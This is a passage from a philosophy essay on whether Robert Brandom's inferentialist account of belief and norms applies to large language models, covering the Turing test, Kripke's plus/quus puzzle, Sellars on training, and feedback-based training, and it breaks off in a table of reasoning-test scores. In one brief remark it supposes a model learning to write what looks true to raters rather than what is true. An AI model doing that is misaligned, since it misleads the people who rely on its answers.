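But if the hunter means something slightly different from Tom by every word, how does Tom know what the hunter's premises are? Brandom answers that people at least share the words themselves and much of what they do with them. Ernest Rutherford's beliefs about electrons differed from a modern physicist's, but both would talk about electrons when they saw lightning, and both would avoid touching metal they thought was carrying a high current. Overlaps like these let one speaker map another's words onto her own, though often imperfectly. Understanding then comes in degrees, as it did with the metallurgist's grasp of "tellurium", and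 that seems about right.

Brandom also argues that people can share a concept without agreeing about what follows from it. A claim commits a speaker to consequences she hasn't thought of, so the same standard applies to Nadia and Tom when they call a pipe copper, even though they would draw different conclusions. This is a good reply, provided that what follows from a thing's being copper doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and Brandom's account of objectivity has to show that it doesn't.

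Fodor and Lepore also worried that inferential roles can't explain how people understand sentences nobody has said before, presumably by working out their meaning from the words. Brandom explains some of this by looking at which inferences stay good when one word replaces another, but he admits that the method doesn't cover everything. For example, if an apple is both ripe and a McIntosh, it follows that it is red. Neither fact alone implies this, and nobody could discover it by examining the two words separately. Brandom regards this as a fact about language, and it is hard to see how a rival theory would avoid it.

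### Does content involve norms at all?

In *Against Content Normativity*, Glüer and Wikforss (2009) deny Brandom's assumption that the content of a belief is a normative matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* distinguishes two ways content might be normative. Certain norms might hold because a belief has the content it does, so that Nadia ought to do certain things because her belief is about copper. Or, as Brandom's account requires, the belief might have its content because certain norms hold.

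The usual argument for the first starts from the fact that beliefs have correctness conditions. Nadia's belief is correct only if the pipe is copper. Glüer and Wikforss reply that this fact is "normatively innocent", meaning that her belief is true in some circumstances and false in others, but nothing follows about what she ought to do. They think it wouldn't help to add a rule that people ought to believe only what is true, partly because Nadia can't apply the rule without first deciding whether the pipe is copper. Once she has decided, she already has her belief and doesn't need the rule.

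They reject the second version too, which faces a difficulty much like Hattiangadi's. If Nadia's thoughts get their content from rules she follows, and she can follow a rule only by understanding it, then she needed thoughts with content before she could have any.

Brandom could say that he isn't deriving commitments from truth. Nadia is bound because she told Tom that the pipe was copper and let him rely on it, and people clearly do hold one another to what they say. But an opponent can agree and still say that the obligation comes from the act of asserting, while the content of the assertion comes from elsewhere. A promise to deliver a copper pipe also creates an obligation, but that obligation isn't what makes the words mean "copper pipe".

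Brandom needs a separate argument that only norms can give a belief its content. He argues mainly that the alternatives fail, and in particular that dispositions cannot account for error, since whatever a person was disposed to say would count as right. Hattiangadi thinks he dismisses dispositions too quickly, and suggests that a dispositional theory that could account for error would give his inferentialism the foundation it lacks. The dispute is still open. If Glüer and Wikforss are right, much of Brandom's description of conversation could survive, but it would no longer describe what believing consists in.

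### Can everyone be wrong?

Suppose Nadia, Tom, the dealer and everyone else who ever handles the pipe take it to be copper, but it is actually another reddish metal. If norms come from people's attitudes, what makes everyone wrong?

On Brandom's account, a whole community can be mistaken, which would be impossible if being mistaken meant departing from what one's community accepts. His game has no official scorer, and each scorekeeper distinguishes between what is so and what people take to be so, even when everybody takes it to be so. Tom can say "We all think it's copper, but we may be wrong" and make sense. Brandom's argument about copper underground works just as well with "we are committed" in place of "I am committed".

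Laurier (2005), in *Between Phenomenalism and Objectivism*, critically examines whether Brandom's arguments show that social practices can institute objective statuses, and Griffin is "far from persuaded" by what he says on the subject. One possible reason to hesitate is that people can treat a status as objective even if nothing has it. The members of a card club could all distinguish seats that are lucky from seats that only seem lucky, disagree about which are which, and even agree that the whole club might be mistaken, even though no seats are lucky.

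Copper is different because its melting point doesn't depend on anybody's attitude. On Brandom's view, anyone who calls the pipe copper is answerable to that melting point, so an experiment could show that everyone was wrong. But this assumes that the word "copper" already applied only to copper and not to any metal that looks like it. Something must have tied the word to copper, and Brandom's candidate is what people have done with the word, which brings back the gerrymandering objection. He explains quite well how people can make sense of the idea that everyone is wrong, but is less successful at explaining, from social practices alone, what would make it true.

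### Sufficient or necessary?

Participation in the practice might be sufficient for belief, so that every full participant has beliefs, and it might also be necessary, so that only full participants have them. Early in *Making It Explicit*, Brandom says he aims to give sufficient conditions for a set of practices to count as linguistic. Griffin observes that Brandom nevertheless spends much of the book on necessary conditions for having intentional states.

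Dogs, apes and toddlers are evidence only against the claim that participating in social practices is necessary for belief. Griffin grants that it is sufficient. That claim has seemed harmless partly because every full participant so far has been human. People also have brains that store information, so nobody had to decide whether storing information or participating made them believers. Someone who thinks beliefs are inner representations can agree that all human participants have beliefs and still deny that a machine does if it argues well but has no such representations.

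If the six criteria are sufficient for belief, a language model that met them all would have beliefs, whether or not dogs do. A model that met only four or five would not qualify on this basis, but that alone would not show that it has no beliefs. Suppose the model that advised the tenant can draw inferences and withdraw mistaken claims, but nobody can properly hold it responsible for what it tells her. It would follow that the model never believed her deposit was refundable only if the criteria were also necessary for belief, and that is the weaker half of the account. If they are not necessary, the model might still have beliefs in whatever way an ape does.

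A defender of Brandom can make the weaker claim that participation is necessary only for discursive belief, the kind that a believer can state, defend and answer for. This claim is much easier to accept, but it supports a weaker conclusion about language models, since a model that failed the criteria would lack discursive belief but might still have beliefs of another kind.

Anti-normativism casts doubt on positive verdicts about whether models have beliefs, as well as negative ones. If the content of a belief doesn't depend on norms, a model's meeting all six criteria would be evidence, perhaps very good evidence, that it has beliefs, but having beliefs would not consist in meeting those criteria.

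## Did Brandom leave room for a machine that thinks?

None of the six criteria requires a brain, so the account does not obviously exclude machines. Brandom (2007) addressed the question fifteen years before ChatGPT appeared, in the lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*. He named a standard that a machine could in principle meet, then gave reasons to doubt that any program would meet it. The lecture became a chapter of his book *Between Saying and Doing* the following year.

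### The Turing test

Brandom accepts the Turing test, proposed by Alan Turing, as a test of sapience. A machine passes if people who talk to it cannot tell it from a human speaker. If a machine is indistinguishable from other speakers, however long the conversation lasts and whatever it covers, Brandom thinks there is "just no point" in denying that it is talking, and therefore thinking out loud.

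That is a demanding condition. Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, notes that chatbots can pass time-limited versions of the test, but Brandom's version has no time limit. A model might pass for an hour but fail in the third week because it has lost track of what it claimed in the first.

Leighton asks in *Do LLMs Speak?* whether systems without minds could genuinely take part in linguistic practice. Brandom would rule out that combination if "mind" means sapience, because he takes sapience to consist in speaking a language.

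It may seem odd that Brandom, who thinks of belief as a social standing, accepts a test of performance. Tenancy is also a social standing, and nobody acquires it by behaving exactly like a tenant. Brandom's wording may matter here, because he says there would be no point in refusing to count such a machine as a speaker, and counting someone as a speaker is something people do. On that reading, a machine that passed the test would give people an excellent reason to grant it the standing, but passing would not by itself confer it.

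### Long division

Brandom thinks defenders of artificial intelligence were wrong to emphasize symbols. They used to say that the mind is to the brain as software is to hardware, meaning that thinking is manipulating symbols according to rules. But computers also manipulate symbols to model forest fires, and those models are not fires, so anyone who says that a model of thinking is itself thinking needs a theory of thought to support the claim. Brandom would rather ask whether an algorithm could build the ability to speak from simpler abilities.

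His example is long division. Suppose a pupil who can multiply and subtract wants to divide 952 by 7. Seven goes into 9 once, so she writes 1 and subtracts 7, which leaves 2. She brings down the 5 to make 25, writes 3 and subtracts 21, which leaves 4. She brings down the 2 to make 42, writes 6 and subtracts 42. Nothing is left, so the answer is 136. Apart from copying digits, she has only multiplied, subtracted and followed instructions about what to do next, some of which depend on a condition, such as whether any digits remain.

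Brandom calls this algorithmic elaboration. His version of the thesis of artificial intelligence is that some set of abilities meets two conditions:

1. An algorithm can combine these abilities into the ability to speak a language.
2. Something that speaks no language could have each of them.

The language has to be one that people could speak even if they spoke no other, which excludes programming languages such as Fortran. Without the second condition the thesis would be trivial, since one could list "speaking English" as the simple ability and combine it with nothing. Division meets the corresponding condition because children can multiply and subtract before they can divide. Wiggling a finger probably can't be broken down in this way, because a person doesn't do anything else in order to do it.

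A sceptic about Brandom's version of artificial intelligence needs a different argument from Hubert Dreyfus's. Dreyfus had objected that artificial intelligence required programmers to write explicit rules for everything that people know how to do without them. Brandom told Marshall, in *between saying and doing*, that his own doubts are quite different, because his version starts from practical abilities and needs no such rules. He also recommended scorekeeping to artificial intelligence researchers, and said that one version of the computer game *The Sims* already used it.

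### Fridgeons

Brandom admits that he has no conclusive argument against the thesis. His best candidate for an ability that no algorithm could build up is revising one's beliefs after learning something new. Every speaker needs this ability, because understanding a claim means knowing how it affects one's other commitments, and that effect depends on everything else one accepts. When Tom found a steel drain rod inside the pipe, his magnet test stopped counting against copper, but finding a dead mouse would not have changed what the test showed.

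For each inference, a speaker has to tell the facts that would spoil it from the many that would not. Brandom calls the harmless facts the inference's range of counterfactual robustness. Jerry Fodor once defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When the fridge comes on, every particle in the floor becomes a fridgeon, as does every other particle in the universe, but someone about to cross the room can ignore this. In Brandom's other example, a distant death gives Brandom the new property of having the same eye colour as the oldest inhabitant of Provo, Utah.

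Brandom argues that speakers can't make a list of silly properties like these and disregard them for good, because any of them could matter to some inference. If Tom had bet Nadia that his eyes matched those of the oldest person in Provo, he would want to hear about the death. So speakers have to recognize what is irrelevant to each inference, without going through all their beliefs every time something changes.

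Brandom then argues that only a language user can do this. Nobody can ignore what she could not have attended to, and it takes a language to pick out fridgeons or Provo eye colours, so a dog walking across Fodor's kitchen isn't ignoring the fridgeons. Counting the ability to ignore such things among the simple abilities that the algorithm starts from would therefore violate the second condition. Brandom also sees no reason to expect that an algorithm could build this ability out of anything simpler.

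Brandom offers little support for his claim that ignoring is a basic ability, one that can't be broken down into simpler ones. Only people who can divide can carry out a division, but division still breaks down into multiplying and subtracting. *A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism* (Schaefer, 2011) objects that Brandom never makes clear why ignoring has to be basic. He says little about it apart from a footnote suggesting that we have no idea how to break it down. That was a fair report of what people knew in 2007, but not knowing how to do it is weak evidence that it can't be done.

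Schaefer mainly argues that animals face much the same problem and cope with it. A lioness will pounce on a young animal unless large, protective parents are nearby, so an additional fact can defeat her strategy, as it can an inference. While stalking a zebra, she does not consider whether to spin round three times, or whether the pebble beside her paw is smaller than the zebra. She could consider spinning, though, and would if she ended up in a circus where she had to spin for food. If animals can already ignore what doesn't matter, an algorithm for speech can start from that ability without violating the second condition.

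The comparison is imperfect, because a circus trainer could teach a lioness to care about spinning but not about fridgeons. Another of Schaefer's points is a stronger objection to Brandom. Most people have never had a reason for ignoring fridgeons. Their biology, upbringing and surroundings keep fridgeons from occurring to them, and they cross the kitchen safely. Brandom assumes that speakers must sort the relevant from the irrelevant, but for most purposes it may be enough that the irrelevant never occurs to them.

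### Abilities that come from training

Brandom saw that his argument might also rule out humans learning to speak. Babies can't talk, and at some point neither could our ancestors. He needed to explain how anyone started talking if no algorithm can build speech out of abilities that don't involve it.

Brandom answers that people acquire many abilities by training. Someone who draws realistic horses may learn to draw realistic people, even though nobody could write out the steps from one to the other. If the new ability could be reached by an algorithm, we could say exactly and in advance what the learner must do besides exercising the abilities she already has. We can find out whether training works only by trying it, and a method that works on one kind of creature may fail on another.

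Brandom describes the basic unit of training as having four parts: a stimulus, a response by the trainee, the trainer's response to that, and a change in how the trainee is disposed to respond in future. His examples are all of people, but the description closely fits the post-training of a language model. The model answers a prompt, a person or a program grades the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights. A child doesn't deliberately rewire her own brain when she responds to a teacher, so the fact that the algorithm changes the model from outside may not set the two cases apart.

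*A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (Sarkar, 2018) was an early attempt to connect Brandom's ideas with machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions bring rewards in which situations. Sarkar compared each pairing of a situation and an action to a claim, and the pairings that could come next to the claim's consequences. The analogy is strained, because what may happen after an action differs from what a speaker must accept after making a claim. Brandom's own remarks about training offer a more promising connection.

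### Is a trained network still running an algorithm?

Developers of language models don't write rules about which facts to ignore. The models learn from text and feedback, and they now revise what they have said in conversations on almost any subject, though how reliably they do so has to be measured. Brandom's objection therefore seems not to apply to them. He doubted that an algorithm could build up the ability to speak, but he allowed that training could produce it and said that only experience would show what a given course of training achieves. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, objects that only a certain kind of training can teach anything to follow inferential rules. Even if that is right, it counts only against the training that models have had so far and leaves open that a machine could have the right kind.

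However, a trained network is also a program. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes a chatbot as a next-token predictor inside two loops, one that samples tokens to build a reply and one that takes turns with the user. The prediction is mostly multiplying and adding, which a pocket calculator can do without speaking any language. If a chatbot really talks, an algorithm has combined abilities that need no language into the ability to speak one. Both of Brandom's conditions would then hold, and the chatbot would be a counterexample to his pessimism.

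These two readings are compatible. Training explains how a system acquired an ability, and the algorithm is what the system carries out when it uses that ability. A pupil who learned long division through drill still follows an algorithm every time she divides. The model's weights did not change during the tenant's conversation, so it was not being trained when the tenant pointed out the clause on page nine. It withdrew its claim by running the same computation on a longer text.

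Brandom might object to the counterexample that the weights contain what human speakers knew about relevance, so the ability to speak was already one of the components. But people who could divide wrote the instructions for long division, and division still breaks down into simpler abilities.

Brandom has a better reply, which is that arithmetic in the hardware may not count if the simpler abilities used in talking have to belong to the speaker. A pupil who divides by multiplying does both herself, whereas chips in a data centre do a chatbot's multiplying. A person's neurons fire whenever she talks, but she doesn't fire them in order to talk, the way the pupil multiplies in order to divide. Brandom's stated conditions don't clearly require the simpler abilities to be the speaker's own, though his remark about things he does "by doing something else" suggests that he had this in mind.

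Brandom also wanted breaking speech down to explain what speakers know in terms of what they know how to do. Someone who read all the billions of weights in a model would have a complete procedure for producing its replies, but would still not understand why it leaves Fodor's fridge out of a conversation about floors. Engineers may therefore have built what Brandom doubted they could build, without supplying the explanation he wanted from it.

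### What Brandom has said since

Frápolli and Wischin (2019), in *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI, to the Classical Principle*, put the question to Brandom again in an interview. They spoke in July 2018, so his comments on neural networks predate chatbots like ChatGPT. He said he saw no reason in principle why electronic computers could not be "discursive creatures", and that being made of switches instead of cells was no obstacle.

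Brandom distinguished between computers joining our practices, using words that people have already made meaningful, and a group of computers giving meaning to their own messages without our help. He thought the second was much harder but didn't rule out either. A language model that learned from human writing is a candidate only for the first. Some people will object that real speakers can correct the norms of their own practice, while a model takes its norms from its training data. That may be a reason to doubt that models could start a language of their own, but children also begin with norms they had no part in making.

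Brandom told Frápolli and Wischin that computers were already "second-class members" of our community, because people use them for all sorts of purposes and treat them as reporters of what they detect. In the same interview, however, he described the boundary of sapience as a sharp, bright line, and a machine whose reports people merely rely on falls on the non-sapient side, along with the parrot whose owner uses its squawks to find red things.

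Brandom still thought the main difficulty was nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can spoil a good inference. But he now called it the biggest technical challenge, and he was unsure whether neural networks were suited to it. "It remains to be seen," he said, adding that people don't understand their own abilities in this area well enough to say. If networks proved good at it, he expected exciting things to happen. He therefore accepted that whether a machine could think would depend partly on what the machines could do.

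He also complained that there were no good formal representations of this kind of reasoning. His work with Hlobil has since gone some way towards supplying one. Brandom (2025), in *Roles and Reasons*, represents a vocabulary as a pair ⟨L, I⟩, where L is a set of sentences and I contains the good implications, each consisting of a set of premises and a set of conclusions. If L has n sentences, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of premises and 2ⁿ possible sets of conclusions, and so

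2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 4ⁿ

candidate implications. Three sentences give 64 candidates, and a hundred give more than 10⁶⁰. Tom's inference from the magnet can belong to I even if the same inference with the steel rod as a further premise does not.

The notation makes it easy to define the range of robustness that mattered so much in 2007, which is the further premises one can add to an implication while keeping it in I, the set of good implications. Brandom, like Sellars, thinks such ranges matter to the meaning of a claim. But the set only lists the good implications. It includes no method for working out which ones are good, and there are too many candidates for any speaker, human or artificial, to learn one at a time.

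### An appeal to consciousness

Others have used Brandom's theory to deny that current systems understand what they say. Kublikowski (2025), in *What Is Distinctive About Human Intelligence in the Context of Artificial Intelligence?*, follows Brandom in treating understanding as a practical mastery of commitments and entitlements. He then considers a chess program, which is arguably obliged to make legal moves and entitled to move on its turn. He says the program differs from a human player because it has no consciousness, and he concludes for the same reason that ChatGPT has no beliefs.

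Brandom's theory does not support that step. In the 2018 interview he rejected the idea, which he attributed to John Searle, that artificial intelligence without sentience makes no sense. Kublikowski sometimes describes consciousness as awareness of one's own rational activity. That is closer to something Brandom does require, since speakers have to keep score of their own commitments. But one can't assume that a language model lacks consciousness in this sense without finding out how well it keeps track of what it has said.

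Kublikowski also appeals to the problem of relevance, using Margaret Boden's example of Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* A clue asked for two of Jesus's disciples whose names are top-ten baby names and end in the same letter. Watson answered "Matthew and Andrew" at once. A person gave the same answer, but only after thinking of James and Judas and realizing that few parents call a baby Judas. Watson could not have reconsidered in that way. But models that write out their reasoning before they answer often propose a candidate and then reject it, so the example no longer separates people from machines.

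## Do language models follow norms or only match patterns?

Brandom allowed that training might turn a machine into a speaker. Many philosophers think that the training language models receive cannot do this, because it teaches them only which words tend to follow which. These philosophers can agree that a model usually uses "refundable" as the norms for that word require, but deny that it follows those norms, just as planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws without following them as rules. However, it is hard to say what a speaker does beyond using words correctly. In a 1982 book about Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke showed that this difficulty arises even for a child doing sums.

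### Plus and quus

Suppose a pupil has never added a number as large as 57. Her teacher asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a function that Kripke calls quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The suggestion is absurd, but the pupil's record is consistent with it, because every sum she has done so far has the same answer under both functions. She might say that she learned to add two numbers by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting them all. The sceptic will reply that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which means to count in the ordinary way unless either heap had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5.

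The sceptic asked what the pupil ought to say, and her dispositions only determine what she will say. Being disposed to answer 125 doesn't show that she meant plus, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry the 1, she will answer 115. If she meant whatever function fits her answers, 115 would be correct for that function, and she could never get a sum wrong.

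Kripke also argued that a machine's workings don't settle which function it computes, because real machines can break down. If a worn gear makes an adding machine print 5 for 68 + 57, people call that a fault because they know the engineer wanted it to add. A machine with exactly the same gears would be working correctly if someone had built it to compute quus.

### Regulism and regularism

Regulism is Brandom's name for the view that the pupil follows a rule she could state, and that this rule settles what is correct. It fails to answer the sceptic because the pupil also has to apply the rule correctly. To apply the rule for adding, she has to know how to count. If that takes a second rule, she will need a third for applying the second, and so on.

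The opposite view, which Brandom calls regularism, is that following a rule is just behaving regularly, and that a mistake is a departure from the pattern. But the pupil's past sums fit a plus pattern and a quus pattern equally well, so whether she answers 125 or 5, she departs from one of them. This is the gerrymandering objection that Hattiangadi raised against Brandom's example of the stick-wielding hominids.

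Brandom instead holds that norms are at first implicit in what people do. When the pupil writes 115, her teacher crosses it out, and the girl at the next desk tells her she forgot to carry. They can treat the answer as wrong without stating a rule. Kripke's own solution also relies on other people. He thought no fact about the pupil by herself makes her mean plus, and that others say she means it when her answers agree with theirs often enough. Brandom can't accept that being correct is just agreeing with others, because he holds that the whole class could be wrong.

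The teacher's corrections also fit infinitely many rules, so the dispute between Hattiangadi and Brandom's defenders arises here too. However that dispute is resolved, quus gives no special reason to doubt that language models follow rules. All the sums humans have ever done, like all those a model has done, fit some function that differs from addition beyond the largest number processed so far.

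### The argument against language models

The article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" uses the contrast between following a rule and conforming to a pattern to argue that language models do not understand language. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, endorses the argument and extends it to the claim that chatbots only simulate assertion. The argument runs roughly as follows:

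1. A language model's outputs conform to statistical regularities that it acquired in training.
2. Conforming to a regularity, however closely, is not the same as following a norm.
3. So a language model does not follow the norms of inference.
4. Understanding a claim requires following the norms of inference that govern it.
5. So a language model does not understand what it writes.

The second premise is a rejection of regularism, and the fourth comes from the social-practice account. The weak point is the step to the third line, because a pupil who follows the rule for addition also conforms to a regularity. For the step to be valid, the first premise has to mean that a language model does nothing more than conform.

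Sambrotta bases this mainly on how developers train models. A model learns to produce likely sequences of words, so at most it masters norms about which tokens go together. Sambrotta regards these as wholly different in kind from norms about what follows from what.

In pretraining, being correct does amount to matching what people do. The correct token at each step is the one that somebody wrote. If a careless author wrote that copper does not conduct electricity, then "not" is the correct token after "does", and the training algorithm penalizes a model for predicting a true continuation instead.

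Treating the training target as a full description of what a model has learned commits the redescription fallacy, which Millière and Buckner warn against. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that research on the inner workings of models makes it increasingly untenable to say that they merely imitate linguistic patterns. They distinguish three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of computational organization. A network has the first, conceptual understanding, when it has formed "features", directions in the mathematical space of its internal activity. They add that such findings count against the mere-imitation view only when combined with a theory of what understanding is.

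Sambrotta could accept all this. A regularity deep inside a network is still a regularity, and Kripke's adding machine example suggests that no mechanism, however complex, can by itself make one answer right and another wrong. The findings are good evidence that models do more than repeat stored phrases. They can't show that a model is subject to any norm, but a brain scan couldn't show that about a person either.

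### What a model can learn from text

In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Gubelmann (2024) is more optimistic about what text can teach. He starts from a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two people stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a very clever octopus listens in on the cable. After learning the patterns in their messages, it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who begs for advice on fighting it off with sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would give itself away because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks.

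Gubelmann adds two more islanders, who have become experts at driving off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. If the octopus listened to them for long enough, it could give excellent advice without ever having seen a stick. It couldn't help before because it hadn't heard enough conversation. Most people couldn't help against a bear either, even though they know what "stick" means.

Gubelmann thinks the worry that the octopus doesn't know what it is talking about comes from a theory on which words get their meaning only by being matched with things. He prefers Brandom's view that words get their meaning from a community's norms for using them. People who follow these norms leave patterns in their writing, and a model can represent the patterns and infer the norms. If Brandom is right, a model that has inferred the norms for a word has inferred its meaning.

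One difficulty is that any body of text fits more than one set of norms, just as the pupil's sums fit more than one function. But the text that models learn from is richer than a list of sums, because people often correct one another online. They object, for example, that a pipe can't be copper if a magnet sticks to it, and sometimes they apologize. A model trained on such exchanges has learned from a record of what people treat as mistakes, which is where Brandom says norms are found.

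Knowing a community's norms is different from being subject to them. A historian may know what a medieval vassal owed his lord without owing anyone military service. Gubelmann also argues that to follow a norm, rather than just happen to act as it requires, someone must be able to choose to break it. With factual claims, that often means being able to lie. A model will write a falsehood if a user wants one for a story, but a sceptic will say that the user made the decision. Gubelmann leaves open whether models understand meaning, and he argues elsewhere that they lack the goals that organisms have.

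Gubelmann's argument therefore supports the fairly modest conclusion that nothing in principle stops a model from learning norms from text. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, credit him with the stronger claim that models take part in norm-governed practices through training on human feedback. His paper does not rely on feedback, but the stronger claim is worth considering. A rater who marks down a model's answer is judging something the model itself produced, whereas people who correct each other in an online forum are not correcting the model.

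### How children are trained into language

Sellars saw that a regress threatens accounts of learning rules as well as accounts of applying them. If learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, a child would already need a language to understand those rules. Sellars therefore had to explain how her behaviour could be more than accidentally correct before she could follow a rule. *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* explains that he wanted to make it plausible that a learner could move between positions in a language game "because of the system", without playing a second game about the rules of the first.

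One of his examples was the honeybee's dance, which guides other bees to food. Bees make each turn in the dance because natural selection favoured ancestors whose turns added up to such a dance. It is therefore no accident that the turns fit the pattern, even though no bee intends them to.

Parents shape a child's behaviour as natural selection shaped the bees'. Suppose a toddler says something like "red". Her parents are delighted if she is looking at a red ball, and if the ball is blue they say "No, blue." They also encourage her to go from "It's red" to "It's coloured" but not to "It's green", and to hand over the red ball when someone asks for it. The training Sellars describes covers responding to objects with words (entries), moving from one sentence to another (moves within language) and responding to words with actions (exits).

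In later work, Sellars distinguished what somebody ought to do from what ought to be the case. A clock ought to chime on the quarter hour, but the duty to make sure it does belongs to its owner. A toddler starts out in much the same position as the clock. She ought to say "red" when she sees red things, in the sense that her parents ought to bring this about, and her behaviour comes to fit the rule because they follow it. Once she has learned words like "wrong" and "should" and begun to correct her brother, and eventually herself, she is following rules and training other people.

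Sambrotta's argument leaves out the toddler's case. She says "red" at the right times because people who follow the rule wanted her to, so she doesn't conform to it by chance, though she is not yet following it herself.

### Does feedback count as correction?

In training on human feedback, the model produces two answers to a question about a lease, for example, and a rater prefers one of them, perhaps because the other overlooks a clause. Developers usually train a second network to predict these preferences so that it can score many more answers in the raters' place. In Leighton's example, raters consistently prefer answers that admit a mistake when a user points one out. As in Sellars's explanation of the toddler's "red," the model becomes more likely to admit mistakes because people who hold that one should admit them rewarded it for doing so.

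According to Floridi and colleagues, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that feedback may also give a model's internal states functions that involve the world, and so allow its words to refer to things outside the text. Floridi and colleagues reply that any such reference is borrowed from the people who wrote the training data.

The comparison with the toddler weakens after these first steps. Her parents tell her she is wrong, whereas a rater often says only that one answer is better than another, and may prefer it for being polite or confident. Raters can also reward only what looks right to them. As in the quus example, a model that learned to write what is true could receive the same scores throughout training as one that learned to write what looks true to raters. A child could likewise learn to say whatever pleases her father, but other people will keep correcting her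 throughout her life.

A child also learns from correction while she is talking. Her brother's objection gives her a reason to take back what she said, and it may change how she talks next week. For a language model, the same correction usually doesn't do both. In training, raters' verdicts change the model's weights, but the raters aren't talking to it and needn't give it reasons. In conversation, a tenant can give the model a good reason to retract a claim by pointing to page nine of her lease, but its weights stay the same. Leighton notes that the model might make the same mistake if the conversation started again, and concludes that no genuine revision took place. That seems too strong, because a man with severe amnesia who drops a claim on hearing a good objection has changed his mind, even if he makes the same claim tomorrow.

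Floridi and colleagues have a more basic objection. They say that optimization changes a model's parameters, but that the model does not understand the reward signal as a reason and cannot reflect on whether to accept it. They conclude that people use models within normative practices but that the models do not participate in them.

They are right that the reward is not a reason for the model. The score changes the weights after the answer is complete, and the model doesn't have to process it as text. But it is hard to see why the reward would have to be a reason. A father's smile is not a reason to think a ball is red, and a toddler who thought it was would misunderstand what reasons are. The smile helps train her, and the training succeeds if she can later respond to actual reasons. So we should ask whether a trained model treats the clause on page nine as a reason against what it said,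 which the nature of the reward signal doesn't settle.

Floridi and colleagues say that commitments presuppose conscious agency and mental states, and they present this as a requirement of Brandom's inferentialism. But Brandom explains beliefs in terms of commitments, so he can't require a model to have beliefs before it can have commitments.

Developers can also train models using written principles. In a method that the AI company Anthropic described in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft in light of a principle, and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. They then have a model compare pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace some of the human raters' choices.

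This is closer to the stage at which a parent can tell a child not to interrupt and explain why. The criticism identifies a fault in the draft, and the model removes it when rewriting the answer, so the criticism at least functions as a reason. But concluding that the model follows a norm because somebody wrote the norm down would be regulism. A principle against misleading people doesn't settle whether leaving out the clause about moving before June misleads the tenant. A more detailed principle would settle that case but leave others open. How the model applies the principle depends on what it has already learned from text and feedback.

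The parents in Sellars's account could follow the rules they were teaching, but when one model grades another, it may be that neither is following a rule. If so, the claim that this is training in a norm depends on the people who wrote the principles and who object when the grading goes wrong.

### Does the argument rule out children?

A model's statistical workings don't by themselves show that it doesn't follow norms, because the same reasoning would imply that a child doesn't understand "red". As she learns, some connections between her neurons grow stronger and others weaker, depending on what she hears and how people react to her. A complete physical description of this process would not mention a reason or a mistake, but that doesn't show that she merely conforms to regularities.

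Brandom holds that norms don't appear in descriptions of that kind, so their absence from a description of a network isn't evidence that the model follows no norms. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, also uses Brandom's theory to argue that the extreme complexity of neural networks doesn't stop AI systems from qualifying as rational agents. In Marchettoni's view, any system that can give reasons and ask others for theirs has a place in the space of reasons.

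Sambrotta has a better argument, and it doesn't depend on statistics. When adults treat a child's remark as wrong, they take her to have made a commitment and to be answerable for it. This brings her into a practice, whereas a model's trainers only calibrate its outputs. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes a similar view of models after training. They generate candidate moves in the game of giving and asking for reasons, and humans determine the standing of each move. A system that only receives assessments is not a scorekeeper, because keeping score requires participants to assess one another.

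This is the sceptic's best answer, because it explains why a child's brain is not a counterexample. A child with the same brain who grew up without company would not become a speaker. But the contrast is less sharp than Sambrotta suggests. Parents don't seriously hold a one-year-old responsible for what she says, but they treat her as answerable before she is, partly in play, and this helps her become answerable. People are also no longer the only ones doing the assessing, since models grade other models' answers and will tell a tenant that she has misread her lease. *Asymmetric Communication* could reply that people still decide whether the model's objection counts, but adults also decide whether a child's objections count for several years.

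Leighton makes nearly the same distinction. A language model is norm-sensitive, meaning that it tracks norms and adjusts its answers when it violates them, but it is not norm-responsible, because it does not recognize itself as bound by norms or own its commitments. Leighton calls this a difference in kind. That may be right, but every child starts out sensitive to norms and only later becomes responsible for what she says. She becomes responsible by living among people who care what she says, argue with her about it, and remember it the next day. The raters' scores and written principles used in training are a poor substitute for that, and when people do argue with a model, the conversation ordinarily leaves its weights unchanged.

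## How well do language models keep track of what they have said?

Whatever a model tells the tenant stays in the text it processes before each reply, so within a conversation it has a better record of its own claims than most people have of theirs. But to keep score, the model also has to treat its claim that the deposit is refundable as having consequences, and to treat page nine of the lease, but not an annoyed reply, as counting against that claim. Researchers have recently measured much of this, mostly without Brandom in mind. Their results bear on the first three criteria: inference, repair of incompatibilities, and scorekeeping for self and others.

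### Drawing consequences

PrOntoQA is a test of short deduction puzzles. A puzzle might state that every cat is an insect, that every insect is made of metal and that Rex is a cat, and then ask whether it is true or false that Rex is made of metal. A program generates new puzzles on demand, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) tested nine leading models from three dates on up to 300 of these puzzles each. They used the hardest version, in which the rules contradict common knowledge and the puzzles include irrelevant sentences. Guessing would give a score of about 50%.

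| Date | Model | Correct, question alone | Correct, best instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | GPT-3 | 47% | 69% |
| December 2023 | Gemini | 48% | 77% |
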